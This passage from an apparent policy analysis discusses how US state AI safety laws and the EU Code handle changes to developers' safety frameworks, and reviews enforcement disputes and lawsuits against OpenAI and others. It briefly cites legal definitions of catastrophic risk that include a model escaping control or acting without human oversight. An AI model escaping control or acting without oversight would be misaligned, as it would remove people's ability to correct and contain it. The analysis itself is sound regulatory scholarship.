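Anthropic goes a step beyond California's law by promising, in its separate compliance framework, to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Zhu thinks a redline would also meet the proposed duty, but acknowledges that developers could use redlines to comply in form only, without flagging the edits that matter. A regulator would do better to require both a redline and a list of changes.

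People can disagree about whether a change strengthens or loosens a rule. Meta would probably list its change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" as a strengthening, although it was partly a loosening. If a wrong label could count as a misleading statement, lawyers might label almost every change "clarified". Developers could avoid some of these disputes by quoting the old and new wording side by side and listing the strengthening and loosening parts of a mixed change separately.

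Cost is a weaker objection, because a developer's staff already know what they changed. A more worrying possibility is that developers might make fewer or vaguer commitments so that they have less to list. A duty to list changes would therefore work better alongside a minimum standard for what developers must commit to in their frameworks. In May 2026, the New York state senator who had introduced the final text of the RAISE Act proposed such standards in another bill, also called *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

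Zhu's proposal also keeps the 30-day deadline, so a complete list of changes can still come four weeks after the launch. California and New York already require a report by launch day, and legislators could fix the delay by requiring that report to list every change to the framework since the developer's previous launch. The company in the example would then have had to disclose the move from 50 to 70 by Tuesday. This wouldn't prevent the launch, but the chief executive would know on Monday that customers, journalists and the attorney general were going to read about the change the next day.

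### Rules about how a model talks to people

None of the American framework laws would have applied to the changes in OpenAI's self-harm rules, even if they had been in force. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Harm to 60 distressed users in 60 separate chatbot conversations wouldn't meet this definition. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes all three state laws as limited to the most severe potential harms.

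Under these laws, OpenAI can therefore rewrite its Model Spec without publishing a justification. Without one, it could also drop a voluntary threshold for a lesser harm, such as the old limit on persuasion, unless the danger was great enough to meet the definition.

The EU Code goes further by requiring a Model Report that specifies how the company intends the model to behave. This includes the model's principles, how it ranks instructions, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before a conversation. If a rule change materially alters a model's behaviour, the company may have to update the report and add a changelog. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the AI Office an update at least every six months. The AI Office could then compare two versions of a self-harm rule, but the Code doesn't require the company to show that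 comparison to the public.

The Code also requires companies to report harm to individuals. If a company learns that its model was involved in a person's death, or suspects a reasonable likelihood that the model led to it, the company generally has ten days to report the death to the AI Office. For serious harm to someone's mental health, the deadline is 15 days. These reports concern what the model did, so they might not mention a rule the company had changed beforehand.

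### Enforcement so far

An early accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had broken one of its own safety rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The following account of the dispute is based on common reports and still needs checking against the original complaint and OpenAI's system card. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without the safeguards its framework required against a High model acting harmfully on its own, and had therefore violated SB 53's requirement to comply with that framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

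If that account is right, the dispute depends on what the framework meant on 5 February, so internal guidance from before the launch would be the best evidence. A developer in this position also has good reason to clarify the framework's wording before the next launch.

The Midas Project can't bring such a case under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. MultiState reports that New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to their attorneys general. If an attorney general doesn't act, the public may never learn whether the accusation was weak or the office was too busy to pursue it.

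Other cases rely on older laws about honest dealing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, analyse the suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and that it never kept a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

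None of these is an allegation that OpenAI rewrote a rule so it could release a model. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent findings. Their advantage is that consumer law can cover false claims about everyday safety, which the framework laws leave out.

In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm from their technology, and that no reliable method of controlling it exists. They mainly argue that the companies' protections are inadequate, which could be true even if no one weakened them before a launch.

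The suit matters for safety rules because private groups brought it. California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts have often let plaintiffs use it to challenge violations of other laws that don't themselves give plaintiffs a right to sue. Plaintiffs can ask for an order to stop the practice but not for penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property. If a court let a group use the unfair competition law to enforce SB 53, someone other than the attorney general could demand the drafts and test results behind a changed threshold. The companies would probably object that California deliberately left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general.
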